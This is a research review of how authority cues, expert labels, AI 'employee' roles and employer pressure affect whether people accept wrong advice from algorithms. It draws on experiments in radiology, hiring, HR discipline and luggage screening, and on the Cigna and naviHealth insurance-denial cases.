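The label raises her acceptance of wrong advice from 25% to 100% with either adviser, so the authority-cued error rate is 75 percentage points in both cases. With the 70% adviser she loses 50 correct decisions, and with the 90% adviser she gains 150. The difference comes from the right advice that she would otherwise have rejected. If $a$ is again the share of right advice accepted and $p$ the share of advice that is right, a cue changes the share of correct decisions by

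$$p\,(a_{\text{cue}} - a_{\text{no cue}}) - (1-p)\,(w_{\text{cue}} - w_{\text{no cue}}).$$

Researchers testing authority cues need to report how often people accept correct advice as well as incorrect advice. If a label raises both rates, it has made people more compliant, and whether that helps depends on how good the advice is. If it raises only the acceptance of correct advice, it is helping people tell good advice from bad, which seems unlikely for a label alone.

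A lender could measure the authority-cued error rate in a real office by randomly assigning the label to seeded cases, whose right answers it knows. If reviewers accepted 120 of 200 wrong recommendations with the label and 90 of 200 without it, the rate would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, or more if only a few reviewers made the decisions. Without seeded cases, a lender whose model is wrong on one file in ten would need about 4,000 files to collect 400 wrong recommendations, and someone would have to identify them. The rate is an average, so it may be zero even if the label makes some reviewers accept more wrong recommendations and others reject more.

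### Advice from an "expert system"

Much of the early research used expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules meant to capture a specialist's knowledge. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, asked 84 people about advice from such systems and from human advisers. When the arguments were the same, participants thought the expert systems were more objective and rational than the human advisers. They also thought a problem was easier when the researchers attributed the advice to an expert system and displayed it as a set of rules.

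People could hold these opinions about advisers and still notice bad advice. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, tested whether they did by giving 71 participants computer advice that was always wrong. Participants decided on sentences in three law cases, using the computer's recommendation and an attorney's notes, which always contained the correct sentence. Thirty-six participants agreed with the computer every time, and 35 disagreed at least once.

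Participants who always agreed with the system reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and remembered less about them. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead. He drew on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people examine an argument if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on surface features such as the speaker's supposed expertise. On this reading, most of the errors came from not looking at the evidence, as Skitka had concluded about her flight simulator study. But the two groups were defined by how participants behaved, and people who were bored by law cases would have read less, remembered less and agreed more, whatever the computer was called.

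The 1999 experiment also can't show how many of the errors, if any, were caused by the expert label. Spain (2009) points out in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* that Dijkstra never compared different levels of expertise. No participants received the same wrong advice from a system described as a beginner.

Some direct evidence suggests that signs of authority reduce checking. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) reports an experiment in which people examined fewer pieces of information and were more likely to accept an automated diagnosis, even a wrong one, when the system displayed high confidence in it. Unlike a title, a confidence rating can vary from case to case, and it is useful evidence if the system is right more often when its confidence is high. But a reviewer who checks less whenever confidence is high will miss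 errors that the system makes with high confidence.

### The same aid as "expert" and "novice"

Spain's own experiment comes much closer to measuring authority-cued error. Participants played military inspectors looking for hidden targets in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second. For three-quarters of the images, a detection system then reported that a target could be present, with a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. For the rest, it gave no advice. The confidence ratings were accurate, so 75% of the images rated 75% contained a target. Participants decided whether each image contained a target and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

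Eighty participants each worked through 192 images with one of two systems that performed identically. Half used "Super Contrast Detector", described as an expert system already in use in military operations, and half used "Contrast Detector", described as a novice.

| Average per participant | "Expert" | "Novice" |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system's advice (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Reported a target after advice | 58% | 52% |
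| Reported a target when there was none | 51% | 45% |

The expert description increased the false-alarm rate by six percentage points. This increase is only roughly an authority-cued error rate, because the false-alarm figures include images on which the system gave no advice, and because a message that gives a target a 25% chance is at most a weak recommendation to report one.

The participants with the "expert" didn't score significantly better. They seem to have reported more targets, both correctly and incorrectly, as one would expect from the table of the underwriter's decisions when half the advice is wrong. Aided participants as a whole were also no better than unaided ones at telling images with targets from images without.

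A smaller experiment with the same task suggests that an expert label matters most when the images are hard to read. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested 41 students on clear and blurred images. With clear images, the expert description made no significant difference. With blurred images and a system that was 50% confident, students using the "expert" raised false alarms on 68% of the images without a target, compared with 58% for the "novice". At 75% confidence the figures were 87% and 74%, though that difference could be due to chance.

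This fits the disagreement calculation. A student who can see that there is no target has little reason to defer, but if she sees only a blur, she has little basis for her own judgement, and even a slightly higher opinion of the system can change her decision. The label affected decisions even at 50% confidence, when the advice was uninformative because a target was present exactly half the time. The same may be true of an underwriter with a thin or contradictory file. In Spain's larger experiment, however, the label's effect on false alarms did not differ significantly between clear and blurred images, so the evidence that ambiguity strengthens the label's effect is only moderate.

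The labels in these experiments also came with claims about each system's quality. Spain and Bliss told students that the expert system had sophisticated algorithms and superior test scores, and that the novice was obsolete and had tested poorly. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to follow the "expert" more. The extra errors came from false information about accuracy, and a vendor's inflated test results might cause errors in the same way. A title alone might have had a smaller effect.

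### When the expert makes mistakes

People form expectations of an adviser from its label, and experience can then contradict them. In an experiment that Madhavan and Wiegmann published in 2007, which Spain describes in detail, participants screened 200 simulated bags for forbidden items with help from an adviser. The researchers varied whether the adviser was a person or a machine, whether they called it a novice or an expert, and whether it was right 70% or 90% of the time.

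Participants trusted expert advisers more than novices. When the automated adviser was right 70% of the time, participants with the "expert" at first followed its advice more than those with the "novice" did. The difference faded as they learned how often the adviser was wrong, and by the end the "expert" group followed the advice less. Participants thought the "expert" machine was more reliable than the "novice" when both were right 90% of the time, but less reliable when both were right 70% of the time.

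That the "novice" overtook the "expert" suggests that people judged errors against what the description had led them to expect. If they had only learned the adviser's true accuracy, both groups would have ended up treating it alike. Researchers explain the result with the "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines will perform flawlessly, which makes their errors memorable, while a novice's mistakes are unsurprising.

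People may hold expert machines to a higher standard than expert humans. Madhavan's (2005) dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, which also used luggage screening, found that participants depended more on "novice" automation than on "novice" people. But once automated "experts" made errors, participants followed them significantly less than they followed human "experts". Participants always rated their trust higher in the automation than in the humans, so their stated trust was a poor guide to which adviser they followed.

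Expectations set by a general description may wear off in the same way. In another experiment Spain recounts, Mayer (2008) told participants to expect high, low or standard performance from a system that managed a warehouse. Those with high expectations depended on it more, but only during the first session.

These findings are reassuring only if reviewers see the errors. A luggage screener who finds out every few bags that the machine was wrong can learn to discount its label. An underwriter rarely gets such feedback, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's record made no difference to people who received none. A false expert label may therefore last much longer in lending than in the laboratory. Conversely, if a lender presents a fairly good model as an expert and its reviewers happen to see a few embarrassing failures, they may override it more than they would have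 without the label.

### Human advisers and machines

Results for the labels "human" and "algorithm" look contradictory, partly because researchers have compared algorithms with very different kinds of people.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 126 students chose a route for a military convoy. A computerised map favoured the route with the fewest past bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it, while an intelligence officer in a video recommended a different route. Students who saw the task as riskier trusted the officer more, and those who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. These are correlations, so risk and workload may not have caused the differences in trust. The officer and the map also differed in presentation, because students saw and heard the officer speak for half a minute.

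Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, described a human and an automated adviser as more or less expert. Participants generally trusted the human more, even when the automated adviser seemed comparable to an expert. They trusted the machine more only when it was described as having far greater expertise than the human. Their trust was also a good predictor of whose advice they used.

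That link between trust and use may not last. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people doing an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from a machine and from what they believed was another person. Participants often ignored both. Among those who used the advice, liking the machine more than the human predicted greater use of the machine's advice in the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust predicted whose advice they used.

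Other experiments show the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical figures and attributed them either to an algorithm or to other people. The figures were averages of earlier participants' answers, so both descriptions were true. Each participant made an estimate, saw the advice and then made a final estimate, so the researchers could compute the weight of advice.

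| Task | Participants | Weight when attributed to an algorithm | Weight when attributed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting where songs would rank in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then saw advice of 163 would typically have raised the guess by nine pounds if the advice came from an algorithm and by six if it came from people. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

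These results don't contradict the convoy experiments, because the human advisers here were strangers with no claim to expertise. People can reasonably expect an algorithm to guess weights better than a random stranger, and also expect an intelligence officer to have information that isn't on a map. They seem to judge which adviser is likely to be better, and the label "algorithm" or "human" is only one of the things they consider.

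The preference for algorithms weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to a reviewer's position. It also weakened among national security professionals who regularly make forecasts. They relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. An experienced underwriter may also be less influenced by the word "algorithm" than these experiments with the general public suggest, and that could make her decisions worse.

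The advice in the photograph task was one pound from the truth, so relying on it more improved people's estimates. Their estimates would have become less accurate if they had relied that much on badly wrong advice. None of these findings measures the errors that authority cues cause.

### Doctors who rated the AI lower and followed it anyway

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how professionals respond to advice that is sometimes wrong. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each participant judged eight cases with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from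 an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label had no significant effect on either group's diagnostic accuracy, but the quality of the advice had a very large effect.

The most likely explanation is that a low opinion of a source doesn't help anyone read an X-ray. A radiologist who has overlooked a small area of collapsed lung can think poorly of an AI that calls the image normal and still have no other diagnosis to offer. Similarly, an underwriter who distrusts a score but finds nothing wrong in the file needs a reason to override it, and distrust of the source rarely gives her one. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what radiologists really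 thought.

About 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis on both of the cases with wrong advice, and 28% resisted the advice both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong on both and 17% resisted both times. Gaube and colleagues took this as a sign that some physicians are consistently susceptible, but with only two cases each, chance would produce much the same pattern. The radiologists went wrong on about half of these cases, and if each case had been a coin toss, a quarter of them would have failed both and a quarter would have passed both. If an insurer used so short a test to identify susceptible reviewers, the results would mostly reflect chance.

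The experiment is a limited test of authority cues. Both labels, an AI system and an experienced radiologist, carried status, and no group received advice attributed to a medical student or advice with no label. If both labels raised acceptance of wrong advice by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal the effect. There was also no group without advice, so the physicians might have made some of the wrong diagnoses anyway. And because each physician saw so little wrong advice, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the label.

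### Mislabelled financial advice

Labels and writing style usually come together. A certified financial planner and a chatbot may recommend the same thing in different words, and readers may react to the wording. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, August 2026) separated label from style. It presented advice on eight personal finance problems in three styles: neutral and analytical like an AI assistant, structured and principled like a planner, and informal like an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. Some of the 285 American participants saw correct labels, some saw none and some saw wrong ones. Each participant rated the advice on four of the problems, using ten scales.

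Even without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of the ten scales. The largest difference, 0.6 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Correct labels added little, but when the AI-style advice was labelled as coming from a planner or a forum, its ratings for fit and overall quality each rose by 0.42 standard deviations.

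The rise in fit is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because AI-style advice also scored 0.40 higher on that scale with a correct AI label than with no label. Participants may have responded to having any label. Overall quality is the only scale on which a false label clearly had an effect that a correct one did not. The researchers report no such effect on participants' stated willingness to trust or rely on the advice.

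The participants rated advice written for somebody else's finances. They made no decisions, didn't review an algorithm's recommendation on a customer's case, and had no planted errors to catch. In Gaube's study, the radiologists' ratings changed but their diagnoses didn't, so a change in ratings is a weak basis for predicting what an underwriter would approve.

In an exploratory analysis, participants distinguished most between the writing styles when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, and less when it was labeled as coming from an expert. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that people may read more critically when they think a machine wrote the advice and defer more when they think an expert did. If reviewers do the same, an expert label would make them less likely to read the advice closely enough to notice when it is wrong.

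## Employer pressure to agree with the algorithm, and the evidence from insurance claims

A claims reviewer can think poorly of a model and still approve nearly everything it proposes if her employer makes it easier to agree. The employer can do this without claiming that the model is accurate. It might set a target for how often she agrees, or require a written justification only when she overrides the model. It might investigate overrides that go wrong but ignore approvals that do. It might also give the model a job title and a place in the chain of approval, so that rejecting its advice feels like overruling a colleague.

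*From Tool to Agent* (2026) examines workers' experiences with AI in different workplace roles. When an AI system assigned schedules or resources, workers found that compliance was the default and deviating had bad consequences, and managers' oversight reinforced this. Workers also had fewer chances to ask a manager or colleague about an assignment or negotiate an exception. Managers, however, knew how one person's deviation could disrupt everyone else's work. These personal accounts don't measure errors, but they suggest that an employer can have a decent reason for wanting agreement.

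### How targets and penalties change a decision

The harm from an agreement target is easy to calculate. If a model is right on 90% of files, a reviewer who never made a mistake would agree with it 90% of the time. With a target of 95%, she would have to accept half of the wrong recommendations to keep her job. In general, if the target $t$ is higher than the model's accuracy $p$, the share of wrong recommendations she must accept is at least

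$$\frac{t-p}{1-p}.$$

Paperwork and blame work less directly, by changing how sure she has to be before an override is worth the risk to her. Let $s$ be the probability, in her judgement, that a yes-or-no recommendation is wrong. An override costs her $c$ in extra work. If she overrides and is mistaken, she suffers blame $B_o$, and if she follows wrong advice she suffers blame $B_f$. An override is then in her own interest when

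$$s\,B_f > (1-s)\,B_o + c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > \frac{B_o + c}{B_o + B_f}.$$

| Employer's policy | Blame for a mistaken override | Blame for following wrong advice | Extra work | How sure she must be to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame | 100 | 100 | 0 | over 50% |
| Equal blame, with paperwork | 100 | 100 | 20 | over 60% |
| Blame mainly for overrides | 100 | 20 | 0 | over 83% |
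| Blame mainly for overrides, with paperwork | 100 | 20 | 20 | never worthwhile |

Under the last policy, she gains nothing by overriding a recommendation that she knows is wrong. She may well override it anyway out of conscience, which the calculation leaves out, but the calculation shows that an employer can easily create a conflict between her conscience and her interests.

Some pressure to agree can improve decisions. Reviewer A in the first section overrode more correct recommendations than incorrect ones, and her employer would have gained by pressing her to override only when she was surer. This pressure works best if reviewers feel surer of their good overrides than of their bad ones. If they are equally sure of both, it removes good and bad overrides alike.

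### Bonuses for following the advice

The operations researchers Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment to test whether managers penalise people for departing from an algorithm's advice. Decision-makers chose between an AI recommendation and their own judgement, and managers then awarded them bonuses. The managers gave smaller bonuses to those who departed from the advice, even when the departure led to a better decision (reported in Workplace Journal, 2025).

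The researchers also varied whether managers could see all the recommendations, only one or none, according to a press release distributed by ResponseSource. That comparison ought to be informative, since a manager who never sees the advice can't punish anyone for ignoring it, but the press release doesn't give the results for each condition. It also omits the number of participants and the size of the pay cut. The finding is therefore evidence that such penalties occur, but not of how large they are. The press release also says the experiment clearly shows over-reliance on AI in many organisations, which a laboratory experiment can't show.

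Paying less for a successful override is sometimes reasonable. If an underwriter lends to an applicant the model recommended rejecting, and 70% of such applicants would repay, one repayment is very weak evidence that she chose well. A bank that rewarded every successful override would partly be rewarding luck. To judge the decision, her manager needs to read the file and see whether she had evidence the model lacked. Checking whether she agreed with the model is much quicker. In lending and insurance, where often nobody learns what the right decision was, a busy manager may have little else to go on and can come to treat agreement as a sign of diligence.

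The penalty may also affect cases that no manager examines. A reviewer who has lost part of a bonus for overriding the algorithm has a reason to accept later recommendations, even doubtful ones. An experiment on bonuses would need many rounds to measure this effect.

### Going along with advice that is obviously wrong

People may follow an algorithm against their own judgement even with no bonus at stake. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies with 1,445 crowd workers, who are paid to do short tasks online. They modelled the studies on classic conformity research, in which people gave plainly wrong answers to easy questions after hearing a group do so. The workers classified simple images, which they could do perfectly without help, and an AI gave them some wrong recommendations. Substantial percentages followed those recommendations. In an earlier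 conference version, *TURNING OFF YOUR BETTER JUDGEMENT*, which covered three studies and 1,085 people, Liel and Zalmanson (2023) reported that this happened in between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks.

Because the task was easy, informational influence is a less likely explanation. An underwriter who defers on a confusing file may believe the model is more accurate, but someone who can already classify an image learns nothing from being told the answer. Liel and Zalmanson argue that normative pressure also contributes, and that it comes from the legitimacy algorithms have within social and work-related structures. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and it accounted for part of the effect.

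This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers measured discomfort but did not assign it at random, so it may accompany some other cause. For instance, a worker may have accepted an answer in a hurry and then felt uneasy about contradicting it because they had already accepted it. Crowd workers also have a practical motive to conform, since clients on some platforms can refuse to pay for answers they consider wrong. A worker might guess that the client expects the AI's answer. That would still be normative influence, but the worker would be trying to please the client and using the AI's answer only as a clue to what the client wanted.

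Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had large real-world effects. This is encouraging for insurance, where a decision can leave a patient with a bill for thousands of dollars. But a reviewer who sees only a screen of procedure codes may not think about the patient.

### Harsh advice about discipline

Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022), in *Fired by an algorithm?*, asked 76 final-year human resources (HR) students to decide how a company should discipline five employees. The scale ran from 0 (no consequence) through verbal counselling, a written warning, and suspension with an improvement plan to 4 (dismissal). Forty-five of the students saw recommendations that they believed came from an algorithm trained on more than 1,000 real cases. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and in four cases had made them harsher than the verdict of six HR professionals.

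| Case | HR professionals | "Algorithm" | Students without advice | Students with advice | Shift toward the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 20 minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 | 28% |
| Theft of $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 | 86% |
| Racism or discrimination, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 | 73% |
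| Sexual harassment, accusation unconfirmed | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 | 74% |

The last column shows how far the advice moved the students' average toward the recommendation, as a share of the distance between the unadvised students' average and the recommendation. It resembles the weight of advice, but it compares advised students with unadvised ones rather than one person's first and second answers.

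Students who saw the recommendations were significantly harsher in all five cases and spent less time on the task (an average of 104 seconds, compared with 133). Bartosiak and Modlinski conclude that people show little readiness to oppose a biased algorithm, but the table shows that the advice led students away from the professionals' answers in only three of the five cases. For theft, the algorithm agreed with the professionals, so the students who followed it weren't following wrong advice. For harassment, students without advice were much more lenient than the professionals, and the exaggerated recommendation brought the average almost exactly to the professionals' answer. That answer may not be the right standard, since it meant suspending someone over an accusation that the company was still investigating.

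The students also moved least where the advice was most extreme. The recommendation to suspend someone for being late a second time was two steps harsher than the professionals' verdict, but it still moved the students 28% of that distance. They seem to have judged the advice to some extent. A biased system may therefore do more damage if all its recommendations are slightly too severe than if a few are outrageous.

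The students faced no penalty for disagreeing, and no group received the same recommendations from a person. So the experiment shows that harsh advice makes decisions harsher, but not how much of the change came from the system's status.

### The AI employee

Some companies give a system official status by treating it as a member of staff. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow chart. AI agents are programs that can act on their own as well as return text. The paper illustrates this with an invented accounts department agent called "Heath Ledger", which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. The agent matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay them, but a human manager must approve any payment.

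Wiles and colleagues use a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole to explain what may happen to that manager. She has formal authority, the right to approve the payment. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it comes from having the information and taking the initiative. If she starts to think of the invoices as Heath's work, she may check them less, which would give the software real authority even though she still approves the payment.

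To test this, the researchers invited the managers back about a week later to review five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. They had 20 minutes to mark as many errors as they could. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the stated author varied at random. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee in the same position.

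The experiment was smaller than the survey. Of the 1,261 managers, 857 took part, and the researchers analysed 813 after removing those who failed an attention check. They scored each manager's review with a measure called F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged passages that really were errors) and recall $R$ (the share of errors that the manager flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

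Across all the managers, the "AI employee" label made no significant difference to any main outcome. The headline results come from managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart.

| | Effect of "AI employee" on all managers | Average with "AI tool", firms with agents on a chart | Effect of "AI employee" in those firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score ($F_1$) | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
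| Errors found | −0.4 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a second review, at a possible cost | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The widely reported 16% drop in error catching is the fall in the combined score. The share of errors that managers found fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%. But managers who thought they had used a tool also missed most of the errors. Managers had only twenty minutes for five documents, and the time limit may have mattered more than any label.

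In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which reports on a July 2026 version of the paper, Wiles interprets the requests for a second review as managers "kicking it down the road". That may be how it felt to them, but asking was usually the right choice under the experiment's rules. Managers who asked for a second review earned money if they had found fewer than half the errors and lost money if they had found more, and most had found fewer than half. In firms with agents on a chart, the label improved the match between managers' requests and their performance by about 17 percentage points. These managers reviewed less well but were better at asking for help, or perhaps they just asked more often when asking usually earned money.

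The value of a second review to an insurer depends on whether the second reviewer checks the file. If he assumes his colleague has already done so, the claim can pass both of them without either reading it.

### How far to trust the subgroup

An effect found in only part of a sample needs more scepticism than one found in the whole, because researchers who measure several outcomes and divide people in several ways will eventually find a group in which the treatment seems to work. According to the paper, the researchers registered the outcomes in advance, which limited their freedom to choose among them afterwards. The result is more credible if they also committed in advance to dividing the managers this way.

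The subgroup is small. Only 713 managers submitted documents that the researchers could score, so if 23% of them worked in firms with AI agents on a chart, the subgroup has about 164 people, or 55 for each of the three labels. The label's effect on the review score differs by an estimated 0.084 between the two kinds of firm, with a standard error of 0.039. If the effect were the same in both, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The evidence for the change in who managers held responsible is weaker, while the evidence on requests for a second review is considerably stronger.

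Within the firms that listed AI agents, managers were randomly assigned a label, so the label is a good explanation for the difference between them. The firms themselves weren't randomly assigned to list AI agents, and they differed from the other firms in several ways. They were larger, their managers were less senior, and they were twice as likely to discourage the use of AI (18% against 9%), although their managers used it more. Any of these differences might explain why the label had an effect only there. Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis using managers' AI use, industry and company size, and found that none of them reproduced the pattern. This makes those explanations less likely, but it doesn't rule out differences they didn't measure.

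Several points support the result. It fits the theory that a job title only matters to people who find it credible, since a manager who has never seen an AI agent on an organisation chart has little reason to take ALEX-3 seriously. The human label did not produce the same drop, so managers weren't simply relaxing whenever someone else had written the documents. Several measures also changed in the direction the theory predicts, though they aren't independent confirmations because they came from the same people.

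There is fair evidence that giving an AI agent an official role can weaken checking in some organisations, but the 16% figure is too uncertain to use for planning. A replication with several hundred managers from firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts would resolve much of the uncertainty.

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that employees became lazier with humanlike AI because they felt they could shift accountability to it. Laziness is his interpretation. The experiment measured what managers marked and whom they held responsible, and the effect appeared only in the subgroup. Kropp also said that companies give AI human traits in the hope that employees will accept it more readily. In the experiment, however, managers who read about ALEX-3 were no keener to adopt AI tools than those who read about a tool, so a company that dropped the title would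 probably lose little.

### Is it the system or the person behind it?

In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 participants and concluded that people follow unethical instructions less readily from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This suggests that an official role alone doesn't give software the authority of a human boss.

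In the first experiment, 491 people imagined being an HR officer at a company that had to cut salaries. They proposed a cut for Jamie Williams, a single parent of a two-year-old. Their supervisor, who also controlled their appraisals and promotions, then told them to cut the salary by $4,151, on the grounds that single parents were likely to be absent more often. The supervisor was a senior HR specialist called Alex Davie for some participants and, for the others, an AI program called CompNet in the same place on the organisation chart.

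Participants moved 31% of the way from their own figure to the supervisor's when the instruction came from Alex, and 24% when it came from CompNet. Someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have raised it to about $1,980 for Alex and $1,760 for CompNet. The difference is modest, but people also resisted the AI more than the human in the last experiment, where they had money at stake. The AI still had some influence, but without a group that heard the same figure from someone with no power over them, it's hard to say how much of that influence came from being the boss.

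Lanz and colleagues attribute the gap to people's belief that an AI has less of a mind. They explored this in the other two experiments by varying how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have, comparing two AI supervisors in one and two human supervisors in the other. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, offer another explanation, based on six experiments with 1,642 participants. Their imaginary supervisors asked for good deeds, such as volunteering or giving money to a colleague in difficulty, and people again complied less with the AI. In one experiment, the supervisor recommended walking 14,000 steps a day for charity. Participants moved 64% of the way toward this figure for a human supervisor and 45% for an AI. Xu and colleagues found that people worried less about how an AI would judge them, which partly explained the gap.

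Fear of being judged could explain both sets of results, since employees may want a human boss's approval whether the boss asks for something kind or cruel. So could a general dislike of machines in moral matters. If fear of judgement is the explanation, a model that proposes denials has little normative influence of its own on a claims reviewer, and most of the pressure comes from the manager who reads the override log.

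Liel and Zalmanson's studies seem to point the other way, since crowd workers followed wrong recommendations more often when they came from an algorithm than when they came from people. But those people only offered answers to easy questions, whereas a manager decides on promotions. Workers may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still care more about their manager's opinion than the algorithm's. The bonus experiment by Kremer and colleagues fits this account, because the penalties for ignoring the AI came from human managers.

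This remains an inference because none of these experiments varied the source of the advice and the presence of a human manager separately. A direct test would give every reviewer the same wrong recommendations from the same model, but tell half of them that a named manager will see each override. If that half accepted more of the wrong recommendations, the difference would be due to the manager.

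### Cigna and naviHealth

None of these experiments tested underwriters or claims handlers either. Two American cases suggest how the same pressures might look inside an insurer, but the evidence comes from journalists, lawsuits and a Senate inquiry, which establish different things.

In March 2023, ProPublica described a system at the health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software flagged claims in which the procedure didn't match a diagnosis that Cigna accepted for it, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

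Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures and didn't involve AI. It also said that the checks took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them.

If the figures are right, automation bias is a poor description of what the doctors did. Nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors had no chance to weigh the software's output against the evidence, and a more sceptical doctor would have done no better under the same procedure. The fault would lie in a process that had doctors sign without time to review the claims. The speed doesn't show that the denials were wrong, however. A rule that matches codes may be right most of the time, and measuring its error rate would require checking the patients' records.

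The case of naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary, is closer to an agreement target. The company manages Medicare Advantage patients' care after they leave hospital, and its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a facility such as a nursing home. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said it used the tool as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to make coverage decisions.

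A 1% target would allow a difference of less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. If the company applied the target to an employee's average across many patients, the employee could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home sooner. A prediction of this kind also estimates what similar patients have needed. Even if it were right on average, some patients would recover faster and others more slowly, and staff who always followed it would be wrong about both groups.

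The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS using records from the companies. Its staff reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. These figures are stronger evidence than an allegation in a lawsuit, but they don't show how many denials were wrong or whether pressure on reviewers caused the increase.

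Patients and their families have sued both insurers. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that nH Predict is wrong more than 90% of the time, based on the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge later reversed. This figure has the same weakness as KFF's appeal figures, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The surviving claims rest partly on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

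In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the Cigna suit to proceed. Both rulings dealt with whether the complaints were legally sufficient, so neither judge decided whether the allegations were true.

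## Evidence from hiring: why some reviewers follow the algorithm and others do not

Recruiters, unlike claims handlers, have taken part in several experiments on algorithmic advice. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) is the most direct test of whether the source of wrong advice matters. Its participants were 694 French professionals who screen job applications, about half of whom had at least three years' screening experience.

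Each participant read a job description for an HR manager and two invented résumés, one from an applicant who matched the description and one from a less suitable applicant. Some participants got no advice, some read excerpts from phone conversations with the head of a recruitment agency that the company had used before, and others saw a ranking from "HR Predict", a fictional system that scored how well each applicant matched the job. Each source recommended the stronger applicant to some participants and the weaker one to others.

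| Advice | Participants who ranked the weaker applicant first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Right, from the human expert | about 26% |
| Right, from the algorithm | about 31% |
| Wrong, from the human expert | 40% |
| Wrong, from the algorithm | 55.4% |

(The two approximate figures come from working backwards from the paper's totals for each source.)

Wrong advice raised the share of bad choices by about 20 percentage points when it came from the algorithm and by about four when it came from the expert, though the four-point increase could easily be chance. More than a third of the recruiters preferred the weaker applicant even without advice, so the algorithm's advice doesn't account for all of the 55%.

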